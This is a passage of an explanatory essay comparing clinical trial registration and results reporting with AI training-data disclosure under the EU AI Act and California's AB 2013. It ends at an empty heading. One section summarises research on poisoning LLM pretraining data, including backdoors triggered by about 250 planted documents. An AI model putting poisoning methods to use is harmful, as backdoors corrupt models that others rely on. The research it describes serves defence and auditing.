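# Clinical trial registration and results reporting as a precedent for disclosing AI training data

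## Background: trial registries and AI training data

A clinical trial registry is a public database in which the organisers of medical studies on people describe each study near its start and, in some registries, post its results after it ends. The best known is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine has run since 2000. A 2007 US law required entries for many trials of drugs and medical devices. More recent laws in the European Union and California require developers of AI models to publish a summary of their training data. In both cases, a company (or sometimes a university) must write its own disclosure of information that outsiders want and that it often has commercial reasons to withhold. The trial requirement is nearly two decades old, so people who draft AI disclosure rules, follow them or check compliance have a long record to consult.

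### Clinical trials and the results that doctors do not see

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or other treatment on people, usually by comparing a group that receives it with a group that receives a placebo or an existing treatment. Williams (2007), in *Clinical Trials Reporting and Publication*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes four phases. Phase I tests for gross side effects and a tolerable dose in 20 to 80 people. Phase II tests whether the treatment works in 100 to 300 people, and Phase III is meant to confirm that it does in 1,000 to 3,000. Phase IV monitors for rare harms after approval. The sponsor is the company, university or agency that starts a trial and is responsible for it. According to a figure Williams cites, industry paid for about 70% of US drug trials at the time, so the sponsor was often the firm that hoped to sell the drug.

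Favourable results are published more often than unfavourable ones, which is called publication bias. Journals have historically preferred successes, and Williams describes a worry that contracts with sponsors might stop investigators from publishing without permission. But editors may be less to blame than this suggests. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023), a history of trial registration, cites a 1993 study that attributed every unpublished trial in its sample to the investigators' own choice.

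The effect on doctors is easiest to see when the published trials can be compared with the full set. Drug companies must report all their Phase II and III trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to win approval, so the agency's review files include the failures. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared those files with the journal literature for 16 antidepressants. The FDA had seven trials of one of them, vilazodone, which clearly beat placebo in only two. Journals published just those two, so a doctor who searched the literature would have found none of the five failures.

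Among the 12 older drugs in the comparison, which the FDA approved between 1987 and 2002, only 11% of negative trials were published as negative. The rest went unpublished or were published in a way that conflicted with the FDA's assessment. Journals overstated these drugs' average advantage over placebo by 0.10 standard deviations. For the four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013, 47% of negative trials were published as negative, and the overstatement fell to 0.05 standard deviations. The newer drugs' average advantage was only 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's data. Reporting improved, but the newer group had only 15 negative trials, and five of the eight that journals omitted or misreported were trials of vilazodone.

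This statistical complaint became a scandal with paroxetine, an antidepressant that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil. Between 1994 and 1998, a predecessor company, SmithKline Beecham, tested the drug in 275 young people with depression in a trial called Study 329. Fernández-González quotes an internal 1998 memo advising that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the company had not demonstrated efficacy. The 2001 journal article on the trial presented the drug as effective and well tolerated. A medical communications firm ghostwrote the article, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, and the company sent copies to doctors prescribing paroxetine for uses the FDA had not approved.

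On 2 June 2004 the attorney general of New York, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. He alleged that the company had conducted at least five studies of Paxil in children and adolescents but published only one (CNN/Money, 2004). The company called the accusations "unfounded" but settled in August for $2.5 million to avoid the cost of a defence (*Drug firm settles New York lawsuit over Paxil data*, 2004). It also agreed to set up an online register with summaries of its trial results. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that published trials had made several drugs in the same class as Paxil look worthwhile for depressed children, but that only fluoxetine still did once researchers added the unpublished trials.

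The paroxetine case combines two failures. At least four trials were never published, and a public list of trials would have exposed their absence. The findings of the trial that was published, Study 329, were misdescribed, and discovering this required access to patients' records, which a list would not have provided. Researchers later obtained the original case report forms for 34% of the participants. They found suicidal behaviour filed under milder labels such as "mood lability", as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts, and concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety.

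The second scandal of 2004 concerned rofecoxib, which Merck sold as the painkiller Vioxx. In June 2000 the FDA received a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the difference was at first explained as naproxen protecting the heart, that a warning was added to the label in April 2002, and that Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a further trial had found the excess risk against placebo as well. More than 80 million people had taken it by then, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Rofecoxib is a less clear example of publication bias than paroxetine, because the FDA had held the heart attack figures for four years, but it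 still had a large political effect. The Senate Finance Committee took testimony within weeks of the withdrawal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* notes, and Williams lists Vioxx and the antidepressants among the products that led Congress to ask whether data from all trials should be public.

### From a directory for patients to a duty to report results

Congress already had a registry to build on, which it had created to help patients find experimental treatments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Modernization Act of 1997 required the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to set up a public list of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. ClinicalTrials.gov opened on 29 February 2000. At first it held mainly studies that NIH funded, according to the agency's chronology, *History, Policies,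 and Laws*. Companies were slow to add their trials. The FDA reportedly found fewer than half of cancer-drug trials on the list in 2002. The 1997 act also did not require anyone to report results.

After the scandals, leading medical journals announced that they would reject papers on unregistered trials, Maine passed its own law on registration and results in 2005, and the World Health Organization built a portal to link the world's registries. By April 2007, eight bills related to the subject were before Congress. Congress then passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA). Section 801 of the act widened the registration duty and added a duty to post results.

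The new duties took effect in stages. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) dates compulsory registration under the act from December 2007, summary results from September 2008 and reports of adverse events from September 2009. The results duty at first covered only products that the FDA had approved for some use, so sponsors did not have to report results for drugs that failed in trials and never reached the market. Congress left the question of whether to cover unapproved products, among others, to later regulation, and the department took nine years to settle it. Its 2016 regulation, the Final Rule, took effect in January 2017, extended the results duty to unapproved products and defined terms that the statute had left vague. Compliance had been low until then, and *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin,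 Tse and colleagues, 2016) attributes this partly to the statute's ambiguity, because sponsors could not always tell whether it covered a given trial.

Registration and results reporting are separate duties. Registration is a public entry that describes a trial: what it tests, on whom, and the main outcome it will measure. US law requires registration within 21 days of the first participant's enrolment, before anyone knows the results. Results reporting means posting tables of summary findings in the registry. These are normally due one year after the primary completion date, the day investigators measured the last participant for the main outcome. The duty applies whether or not a journal publishes the study.

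Registration records a trial's existence and aims before anyone has a motive to hide them. Outsiders can later ask why a results page is empty or who changed the trial's main outcome. Without registration, nobody would know how many results to expect, so nobody could count the missing ones. In 2005 the drug industry's international federation distinguished a registry of ongoing trials from a database of completed ones. According to Fernández-González, the industry has historically resisted disclosing results more than registering trials.

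Each trial has one responsible party who must meet both duties, either the sponsor or an investigator whom the sponsor designates. The duties apply only to what the law calls applicable clinical trials, broadly those that test FDA-regulated drugs or devices beyond the earliest stage. ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and most of them fall outside the legal duty, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). The size of the registry is therefore a poor measure of compliance with the law.

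### What goes into a large AI model

A large language model, the kind of system behind an AI chatbot, starts as a network of numerical parameters, often many billions of them, set roughly at random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run enormous quantities of text through the model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned much about grammar, facts and style, and has memorized some passages word for word. Most of the text typically comes from web pages, and much of the rest comes from books, computer code, scientific papers and licensed archives. Models that handle images or sound learn from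 collections of those.

Later training turns this text predictor into a usable product. Contractors write sample answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind these raters prefer. Developers also train models on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever led to a correct solution. They can also use past conversations with users.

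Synthetic data, which is data generated by another model, can be used at either stage, and it makes it harder to say where training data came from. Suppose one model is trained on a newspaper's archive and then generates a million practice exercises for a second model. The second model's developer can truthfully describe those exercises as synthetic, even though they contain some information from the newspaper.

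Training-data composition means the sources and kinds of data a model was trained on, and their proportions. The proportions in training can differ from those in the original collection, because developers filter the data, remove duplicates and show the model some sources several times. For example, an encyclopedia of 10 billion tokens makes up 1% of a one-trillion-token collection but 4% of a one-trillion-token training run that includes it four times, and a developer could honestly disclose either figure.

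Several groups want this information. Auditors need to know whether the training data includes their test questions, which would inflate the model's score, and whether it covers the languages and populations the model will serve. Researchers want to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. Rights holders, such as authors, publishers and photographers, want to know whether a developer copied their work so that they can seek a licence or sue. Data subjects, the people whose personal details appear in the data, have legal rights over those details in Europe and elsewhere, but can hardly exercise those rights against a company if they do not know that it holds their data.

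A single document will not serve everyone who wants to know what is in the training data. An auditor may need only the proportions by source and language. A novelist wants to know whether a particular book was in the data, a question specialists call a membership query. Even an accurate and complete summary of the data's composition may not answer that question.

Fagan, in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, points out that developers now use trial results to train and calibrate medical AI systems, so results missing from the trial record are also missing from the training data. A model trained on literature that underreports failed trials will tend to overrate treatments, much as a doctor who relied on it would, but the model's users may find the error harder to detect.

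### The disclosure laws and the proposals for AI registries

Two laws now require disclosure about training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task) to publish a summary of the content they used for training, called the "public summary" here. California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their websites.

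Proposals for AI registries have appeared alongside these laws, with rather different requirements. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that governments register models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. The descriptions would go to the government in confidence, and the data files themselves would stay with the developer. Hadfield and her co-authors contrasted this with the draft AI Act of the time, which would have put model details in a public database. They based their proposal on the registers of companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle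 dangerous pathogens, and did not mention clinical trials.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea at length in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Developers would register a frontier model (one of the most capable) before deployment and review the entry twice a year. The entry would give the amount, type and provenance of the training data, along with the computing power used, the security measures, and the method and results of any evaluations. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover. This registry, too, would be largely confidential. McKernon and colleagues mention trials only in passing, in a list of registries they attribute to the FDA, although the National Library of Medicine runs the trial registry.

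The proposal explicitly modelled on the trial registry is Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, a short conference-style abstract from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. It calls for an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" where organisations would register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and societal impacts before release, but it does not cover training data. High-risk systems would have to meet set safety and trust thresholds before deployment. The plan would therefore combine a registry with a licensing system, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov has never decided whether a drug may be sold; the FDA does that in a separate process.

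Academic writers who compare AI with medicine also tend to focus on testing. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, examine an argument that drugs and machine-learning systems both rely on observed associations, have little theory behind them and are largely opaque, so the methods that made drugs trustworthy might do the same for machine learning. They accept the comparison as a source of strategies worth trying, but deny that these similarities show the strategies will work. The same caution seems right for disclosure rules. Drug companies and AI developers both have reasons not to disclose, but a rule that changed the behavior of one group may not work on the other.

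Trial registries arose to solve publication bias, and the closest AI counterpart to that problem is selective reporting of evaluations. A developer that ran ten safety tests and published only the eight with good results would be doing roughly what Spitzer accused GlaxoSmithKline of doing. Training data goes into the product but doesn't show whether the product works, so the case for disclosing it has to rest on its usefulness to auditors, researchers, rights holders and data subjects. Neither disclosure law creates a public list that records training runs when they start, which outsiders could use to notice a missing summary. A training-data law can still borrow other features of the trial system, such as a named filer, a fixed deadline, a standard form and a penalty for not filing.

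## Deciding what must be disclosed

A disclosure form should be designed around what its readers need to do. Readers of clinical trials needed above all to compare what investigators set out to measure with what they later reported. A trial of a heart drug might record blood pressure, heart attacks, deaths and quality of life, each at several dates. A sponsor that can choose its main result after seeing the data will often find something favourable, even if only by chance. Naming the main outcome at registration guards against this.

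*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked new trial reports in five leading medical journals against the outcomes specified in advance. Across 67 trials, 354 of those outcomes were missing from the articles, and authors had added 357 new ones without saying so, or about five of each per trial, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. The counts include minor outcomes as well as main ones, so they do not show that 354 failures were buried. Nobody could have made these counts without a record of the original plan.

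Sponsors also owe disclosure to trial participants. Krishnan (2005) argued in *Unregistered Trials Are Unethical* that most people join trials out of altruism, so a sponsor that suppresses the data betrays their trust and cannot treat the data as private property. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, a study of a Japanese registry, similarly argues that trial results are a kind of social property because patients believe they are adding to medical knowledge.

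This argument applies only partly to AI. Trial participants agreed to take part, and the sponsor owes them the overall result. Most of the writers, photographers and forum users whose work ends up in training data did not agree to take part. They want to know about their own work or personal details, which they cannot learn from totals and categories.

### What a trial entry contains

The Final Rule divides a registration entry into four groups of fields, and the Department of Health and Human Services defines each field. The descriptive fields cover the disease, the treatments, the design of the trial, its start and expected completion dates, the target number of participants, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The recruitment fields give the criteria for joining and, if the trial stopped early, the reason. The other two groups identify the sponsor, the responsible party and the trial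 sites, and record administrative details such as ethics approval. *The ICMJE and URM* reports that medical journal editors had already recommended a minimal set of data and later endorsed a World Health Organization list of 20 fields.

Each outcome in the entry has a name, a metric and a time of measurement. An outcome such as "change in score on a named depression scale, eight weeks after the first dose" keeps the sponsor from choosing among the several scales and dates that "improvement in depression" would allow.

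After the trial, the responsible party fills in results tables. The participant-flow table gives the number of people who started and completed the trial in each group. The baseline table describes them by age, sex and other characteristics, so that readers can see who took the treatment and whether the groups were alike. For every primary and secondary outcome, another table gives the result in each group and the number of people analysed. If that number differs from the number assigned to the group, the responsible party must explain why. The responsible party also labels each reported outcome as primary, secondary, other pre-specified, or post hoc (thought of afterwards).

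The responsible party must report harms in three separate tables. One lists all serious adverse events, another lists other adverse events that affected more than 5% of any group, and the third counts deaths from any cause. The responsible party must also disclose whether an agreement with the sponsor restricts an outside investigator's freedom to discuss or publish the results.

The Final Rule added the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan to the required disclosures, with some redactions allowed. The protocol describes the trial's aims, design and methods, and the analysis plan sets out the calculations. Registry fields alone can mislead readers. *Discrepancies in endpoints between clinical trial protocols and clinical trial registration* reports that 45 of 71 cancer trials had secondary outcomes in the protocol that were absent from the registry. Of 84 missing outcomes, 48 appeared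 in the published reports. A reader comparing those reports with only the registry would have taken the 48 for late additions, although the investigators had planned them from the start.

Although the rule requires detailed reporting, the Department of Health and Human Services explains that the rule does not dictate how sponsors design trials or what data they collect, and does not require data about individual patients. An AI law could likewise require a detailed account of training data without dictating how developers train their models. However, trial sponsors already have most of the numbers they must report because they run trials to collect them, whereas an AI developer may never have recorded who owns each page it scraped and would have to start doing so.

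### The EU template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form for the EU's public summary. The summary serves more purposes than a trial entry. It should help rights holders and data subjects exercise their rights, and help companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data. It should also help researchers and make the market more transparent, for example by revealing that a developer trained one model on the output of another. The summary covers every stage of training and, following the AI Act's preamble, should be "generally comprehensive" without being "technically detailed".

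The template's opening section, on general information, identifies the provider and the model and lists the modalities in the training data, such as text or images. For each modality, the provider ticks one of three size bands. The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band is so wide that one model could have a thousand times as much training text as another in the same band. The boundaries for images are 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video are 10,000 and 1 million hours. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date of the most recent data.

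The next section covers sources, and the amount of detail varies a great deal between them.

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and its modality |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
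| Web pages the provider crawled | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; collection dates; kinds of site; a list of top domains |
| User data | Whether the provider used chats with its models or data from its other services; which services; modality |
| Synthetic data | Modality; the names of generating models that are on the market; information about any others |
| Anything else | A narrative description, for example of books the provider scanned |

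A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the provider used in any one modality. For crawled pages, the provider must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If each scraped a million domains, a large company would name 100,000 and a small one 1,000. A poet whose personal website ranks below the cutoff would not find it on the list. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders who ask whether they used content from a particular unlisted domain.

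The domain list also covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. A developer can instead download Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, which counts as a public dataset. If the archive is large enough, the developer must name and link to it, but only has to describe in general terms how it selected pages from it. Outsiders can search the archive, but they cannot tell whether the developer kept a given page.

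The synthetic-data fields partly address the problem of the newspaper archive that reaches a second model as practice exercises. The provider must name the general-purpose model that generated the exercises, if it is on the market, and link to that model's own summary, if one exists. A reader can then trace the data back one step, but will find the newspaper only if the earlier summary is detailed enough to include it.

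In the final section, on data processing, providers describe how they respected rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining and how they removed illegal content. The section does not cover how they selected data to make the model more capable. The European Commission also states that providers need not disclose the exact mix of their sources, partly to protect trade secrets, so the public summary does not, strictly speaking, disclose the composition of the training data.

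### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 is shorter and has no official form. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics that a developer's documentation must cover. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, when they collected the data, and when they first used it. They must describe the types of data points, give their number (which can be a range), explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and describe any cleaning or other changes. They must also state whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they used synthetic data.

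A yes-or-no answer is easy to give and read, but it is useful only if developers' answers differ. Nearly every developer of a large language model would have to answer yes when asked whether its training data contains copyrighted text or people's names, because any large collection of web pages contains both. A novelist would therefore learn very little from reading that a dataset includes copyrighted material.

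The wording became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the bill originally required "a description" of the datasets. After objections about feasibility and trade secrets, committee amendments reduced this to "a high-level summary", and a later version allowed ranges for the number of data points. The law does not define "high-level", as Conventus Law notes. Its definition of training, quoted in a National Law Review footnote, is rather broad and includes testing, validating and fine-tuning a system. A developer could therefore list a dataset that it used only for testing, and readers might assume that the model had learned from it.

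Without a common form, documents from different developers are hard to compare, because one might count web pages, another tokens and a third files. Trial researchers have had the same problem even with a registry. *Second thoughts on the final rule* points out that they can pool results across trials only if the types and formats of the data match. Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format and a single website for AI disclosures. The EU template supplies the format, but many of its fields call for narrative, which software cannot easily combine.

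### Levels of transparency

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into two levels. At the lower level, the developer only describes the data. Some descriptions cover its contents, such as sources, size, processing, and the presence of personal or copyrighted material. Others cover its supply chain: who collected the data, under what licence, with whose consent, and who labelled it for what pay. At the higher level, the developer gives access to the data itself. The narrowest access is the membership query, which reveals only whether a given document is in the data. Subset access provides a sample or other portion, and full access provides the whole dataset.

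They then match each aim of data transparency with the least disclosure that would achieve it. They judge descriptions to be enough for ten of fourteen specific aims, such as checking that a developer drew on diverse sources or complied with licences. The other four need access to the data. Membership queries are the minimum for people checking whether a model was trained on their name and likeness, authors concerned about their copyright, and auditors looking for test questions. Anyone assessing how well the data represents a population needs a large random sample or the full data.

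Only four of the fourteen aims need membership access, but they include the questions that rights holders, data subjects and auditors are most likely to ask. Shen and colleagues report that no current policy requires such access. Two of the other ten aims concern the pay and working conditions of people who label data. Descriptions would suffice for these two, but neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires such descriptions.

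The EU template comes closest to a membership query, which checks whether a particular work is in the training data, by letting developers voluntarily answer questions about unlisted domains. Even if answers were compulsory, they would be too coarse for many authors. A novelist's book might have reached the developer through a pirate library or somebody else's website, in which case an answer about her own domain would not show whether the book was used.

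### A worked example

Suppose a developer has stored 10 trillion tokens of text after filtering: 7.0 trillion from the web, 1.5 trillion of code, 0.5 trillion from books and 1.0 trillion of synthetic text. The developer thinks highly of the books, so it trains the model on them three times and on everything else once.

| Source | Stored (trillion tokens) | Share of stored data | Times used | Used in training (trillion tokens) | Share of training |
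|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 7.0 | 70% | 1 | 7.0 | 63.6% |
| Code | 1.5 | 15% | 1 | 1.5 | 13.6% |
| Books | 0.5 | 5% | 3 | 1.5 | 13.6% |
| Synthetic | 1.0 | 10% | 1 | 1.0 | 9.1% |
| Total | 10.0 | 100% | | 11.0 | 100% |

Books make up 5% of the stored data but 13.6% of what the model trains on. The stored data contains three times as much code as books, but the model trains on equal amounts of each. A law that requires disclosure of "the proportions" would therefore need to define how they are measured.

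The EU template does require developers to measure size after pre-processing and before training. This developer would therefore report 10 trillion tokens and tick the middle band, whereas the 11 trillion tokens used in training would have put it in the top one. The share from books would not appear whichever count it used. If the developer had licensed the books from publishers, the required fields would show only that it had licensed some text. California's law would not require it to disclose the share either.

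The trial tables give both the number of people assigned to each group and the number analysed, with a reason for any difference. An AI form could similarly require both the tokens stored and the tokens used in training for each source, with a note on repetition. Developers choose how often to repeat a source, so they should already know both numbers. They may well object to publishing them, since the mix of sources is valuable to competitors.

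Even the full table leaves most individual questions unanswered. If a book is roughly 100,000 tokens, 0.5 trillion tokens is about five million books. A novelist would learn that her book could well be among them, which might justify writing to the developer but would not confirm that it was included. The next table shows how much each level of disclosure would tell four people with different questions. Shen and colleagues do not include hazardous material among the aims they map, but the same levels apply to it.

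| Question | Descriptions | Membership query | Random sample | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy my novel? | Whether it used books, and perhaps under what licence | Yes or no | Very unlikely to include it | Yes or no |
| Are my personal details in the data? | Whether there is personal data of some kind | Works for a distinctive text, poorly for a common name | Very unlikely to include them | A search can find them |
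| Are my test questions in the data? | Whether the developer tried to remove them | Finds exact or close copies | Finds only widespread copying | Finds copies and, with more work, paraphrases |
| Is there hazardous material? | Whether the developer filtered for it | Finds only documents the auditor already has | Finds common material, misses rare material | A search can find it |

The hazardous-material row shows a gap in the laws. The EU template's field on removing content covers only illegal content, and detailed laboratory instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen may be legal to publish. AB 2013 covers cleaning in general, so a developer might mention a filter for hazardous material there, but it has no field dedicated to such filters.

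Sampling would not help much if the material is rare. Suppose the 10 trillion tokens come from 10 billion documents, of which 1,000 contain dangerous instructions. A random sample of one million documents would contain 0.1 of them on average, so about nine in ten such samples would contain none. An auditor with full access could find them by searching every document, if the search terms were good.

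### A few hundred documents among billions

Deliberate tampering is even harder to see in a summary. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison.

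Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, they made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

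Those documents would be too few to change the rounded figure for the web row in the composition table above. If 250 were also enough for the invented model, they would account for about 0.000004% of its training tokens. It is uncertain whether they would be enough, because the largest models in the experiment trained on only 260 billion tokens, and the backdoor did nothing worse than make them produce nonsense. In the team's related experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

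Later work has examined whether planted text would reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that text planted on ordinary web pages can survive crawling and filtering, although later instruction training weakened its effect, more so in larger models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. The filters it reproduced did not separate defective text from clean text of the same kind, and one page of such output had ended up in FineWeb, a public training dataset. It concludes that developers need to check either whether the content is correct or where it came from.

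A source list is still of some use here because it can show how much of the data came from places where strangers can post, though not whether anyone poisoned the model. A developer that trained only on licensed archives has a different exposure to poisoning from one that trained on the open web, and an auditor looking for backdoors would want to know which it was. Finding the poisoned documents themselves would require searching the data or testing the model.

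### Inputs and outcomes

The comparison with trials is weakest here. A trial's main outcome is a measurement the investigators chose in advance to determine whether a treatment works. If 30% of patients recovered on the drug and 30% on placebo, the reader has learned what the trial was meant to find out. A statement that 13.6% of training tokens came from books describes an input, and researchers only partly understand how each input affects the finished model.

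In the poisoning experiments, for example, the number of poisoned documents mattered, but their share of the data hardly did. The share does matter for general quality, but its effect is not fixed. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) replaced a controlled fraction of the training data with corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity (a measure of prediction error), ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

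The exponent a determines how quickly the damage grows. If it is 1, doubling the corrupted share doubles the damage, and if it is 2, the damage quadruples. Halder and colleagues prove that a should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the corrupted share around an ideal clean solution. But their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and both constants changed with the size of the model and the stage of training. Someone who knew only that 1% of a model's data was corrupt therefore could not work out the damage.

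Bias is also hard to infer from training data. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can compensate for underrepresentation by giving a group's examples extra weight, or can introduce bias while training on a balanced dataset. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats two groups differently should test the model.

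Trial registries also disclose inputs. The baseline table describes the participants who entered the trial, much as a composition table describes the data that entered training. Readers interpret the baseline table alongside the outcome table. If a drug worked in a trial whose participants were nearly all men under 50, a doctor has reason to hesitate before prescribing it to a woman of 75. Under the two AI disclosure laws, the developer publishes only something like the baseline table, so readers have to look elsewhere for evidence of what the model does.

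Some people care what data a model was trained on, whatever effect the data had. A photographer can object that a developer copied her pictures whether or not they improved the model. People whose personal data was used are in much the same position. Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is also a fact about inputs, even if nobody can say how many points a model gained from seeing the questions. For these purposes, not knowing how data shapes a model's behaviour is no reason to withhold information about the data.

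Information about the composition of training data has a more modest use in planning audits. If a developer reports almost no Hungarian text, an auditor has good reason to test the model in Hungarian before a hospital in Budapest relies on it. The model might pass because it learned enough from translations or related material. The disclosure is still useful because auditors have limited time and it suggests where to begin.

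This reply seems right, but it supports a narrower law than the usual rhetoric about transparency implies. A law that is also meant to show the public whether a model is safe, fair or accurate needs to require evaluation results, with the measures named in advance as in a clinical trial.

### Registration before training

Neither AI law requires developers to file a plan before training. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* calls trial registration a crucial safeguard against misreporting and warns that journals weaken the incentive to register on time when they do not reject trials that were registered late.

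A planned list of data sources would be a poor equivalent of a trial's main outcome. A sponsor that changes the outcome after seeing the data can present a chance result as a finding. But AI developers ordinarily change the data during training, and adding more code because the model is bad at programming deceives nobody. Trial plans also change for good reasons. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing protocols, acknowledges this and recommends that investigators record the amendments in each new version. AI developers could do the same, but a log of every change to the training data would be long and of little interest to most readers.

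Early registration could add more if developers used it to record commitments they might later want to abandon. They could name the tests they will keep out of the training data, the kinds of material they will exclude, and the evaluations they will run on the finished model. An auditor could then check whether the test questions stayed out of the training data and whether the developer reported every evaluation, including those with embarrassing results. This would restore the comparison between what was promised and what was reported that trial registration makes possible. Even a bare entry for each large training run would make a missing summary easier to notice.

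Developers could also commit to the data itself. Shen and colleagues describe research on methods in which a developer makes a cryptographic commitment to a dataset before training, then proves that every training step used only data consistent with that commitment. The developer need not publish the data, but cannot swap it later without detection. However, these methods depend on exact matches, and a trivial change to a passage produces a completely different cryptographic fingerprint. A developer could therefore prove that it had trained on exactly the data it committed to, even if that data contained a lightly reworded copy of every test question.

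## Deciding who must file, when and where

Before filling in a disclosure form, a company has to work out whether the law covers its trial or model, who must file, and by what date. US trial law now uses a short checklist to determine coverage. The AI laws have to define coverage for products that change far more often than trials do.

### Which trials the law covers

The checklist in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) uses facts that the sponsor enters in the registry anyway. A trial must be interventional, meaning that investigators assign the treatments under a plan. A study that only follows patients whose own doctors chose their drugs does not count. The trial must also study a drug or device that the FDA regulates, so a trial of a new style of psychotherapy is exempt.

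The trial must also have a link to the United States. One trial site in the country or its territories is enough, as is a product that the sponsor makes in the US and exports for a study abroad. An FDA number that permits tests of an experimental product (an IND number for a drug, an IDE number for a device) also counts. The law exempts Phase I drug trials and device feasibility studies, which are small trials of whether a device works as designed.

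Suppose a German company runs a Phase III trial of an antidepressant in Hamburg and Vienna. It makes the drug in Germany and has no US investigational new drug (IND) number, so US law does not require it to register the trial. If it adds one clinic in Boston, the law covers the whole trial.

The definitions cover some studies that a casual reader might not expect. The checklist includes trials with only one group, although the definition of a drug trial in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) refers to a "controlled clinical investigation", which sounds as if it requires a comparison group. The definition for devices also covers the monitoring of some children's devices after they go on sale, which few people would call a trial.

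This checklist applies to trials that began on or after 18 January 2017. For an older trial, outsiders had to infer from the public entry whether the law covered it. The entry gave the phase and the sites, but not the sponsor's IND number or the place where the sponsor made the drug. The law covered a Phase II trial with sites only in India if the drug came from New Jersey, but probably not if it came from Mumbai. Researchers who counted missing results therefore had to use lists of "probable" or "highly likely" applicable clinical trials, and a listed sponsor could reply that the law had never applied to its trial.

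### Who files, and by when

A sponsor can make the trial's lead investigator the responsible party only if that investigator runs the trial, controls the data and has the right to publish the results. A company therefore cannot pass the duty to file to an academic whose contract forbids her to publish.

Both deadlines run from events that the trial's staff already record. If the first participant enrols on 1 March 2024, the responsible party must register the trial by 22 March. If investigators take the last measurement of the main outcome on 10 June 2025, the results are due by 10 June 2026. Results for secondary outcomes that take longer to measure are due later, and a sponsor still seeking approval for its product can delay the results by filing a certificate.

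While a trial is under way, its primary completion date is only the sponsor's estimate. Recruitment often runs late, so outsiders may see the results deadline move several times before it becomes fixed.

### Drugs approved after the trial ended

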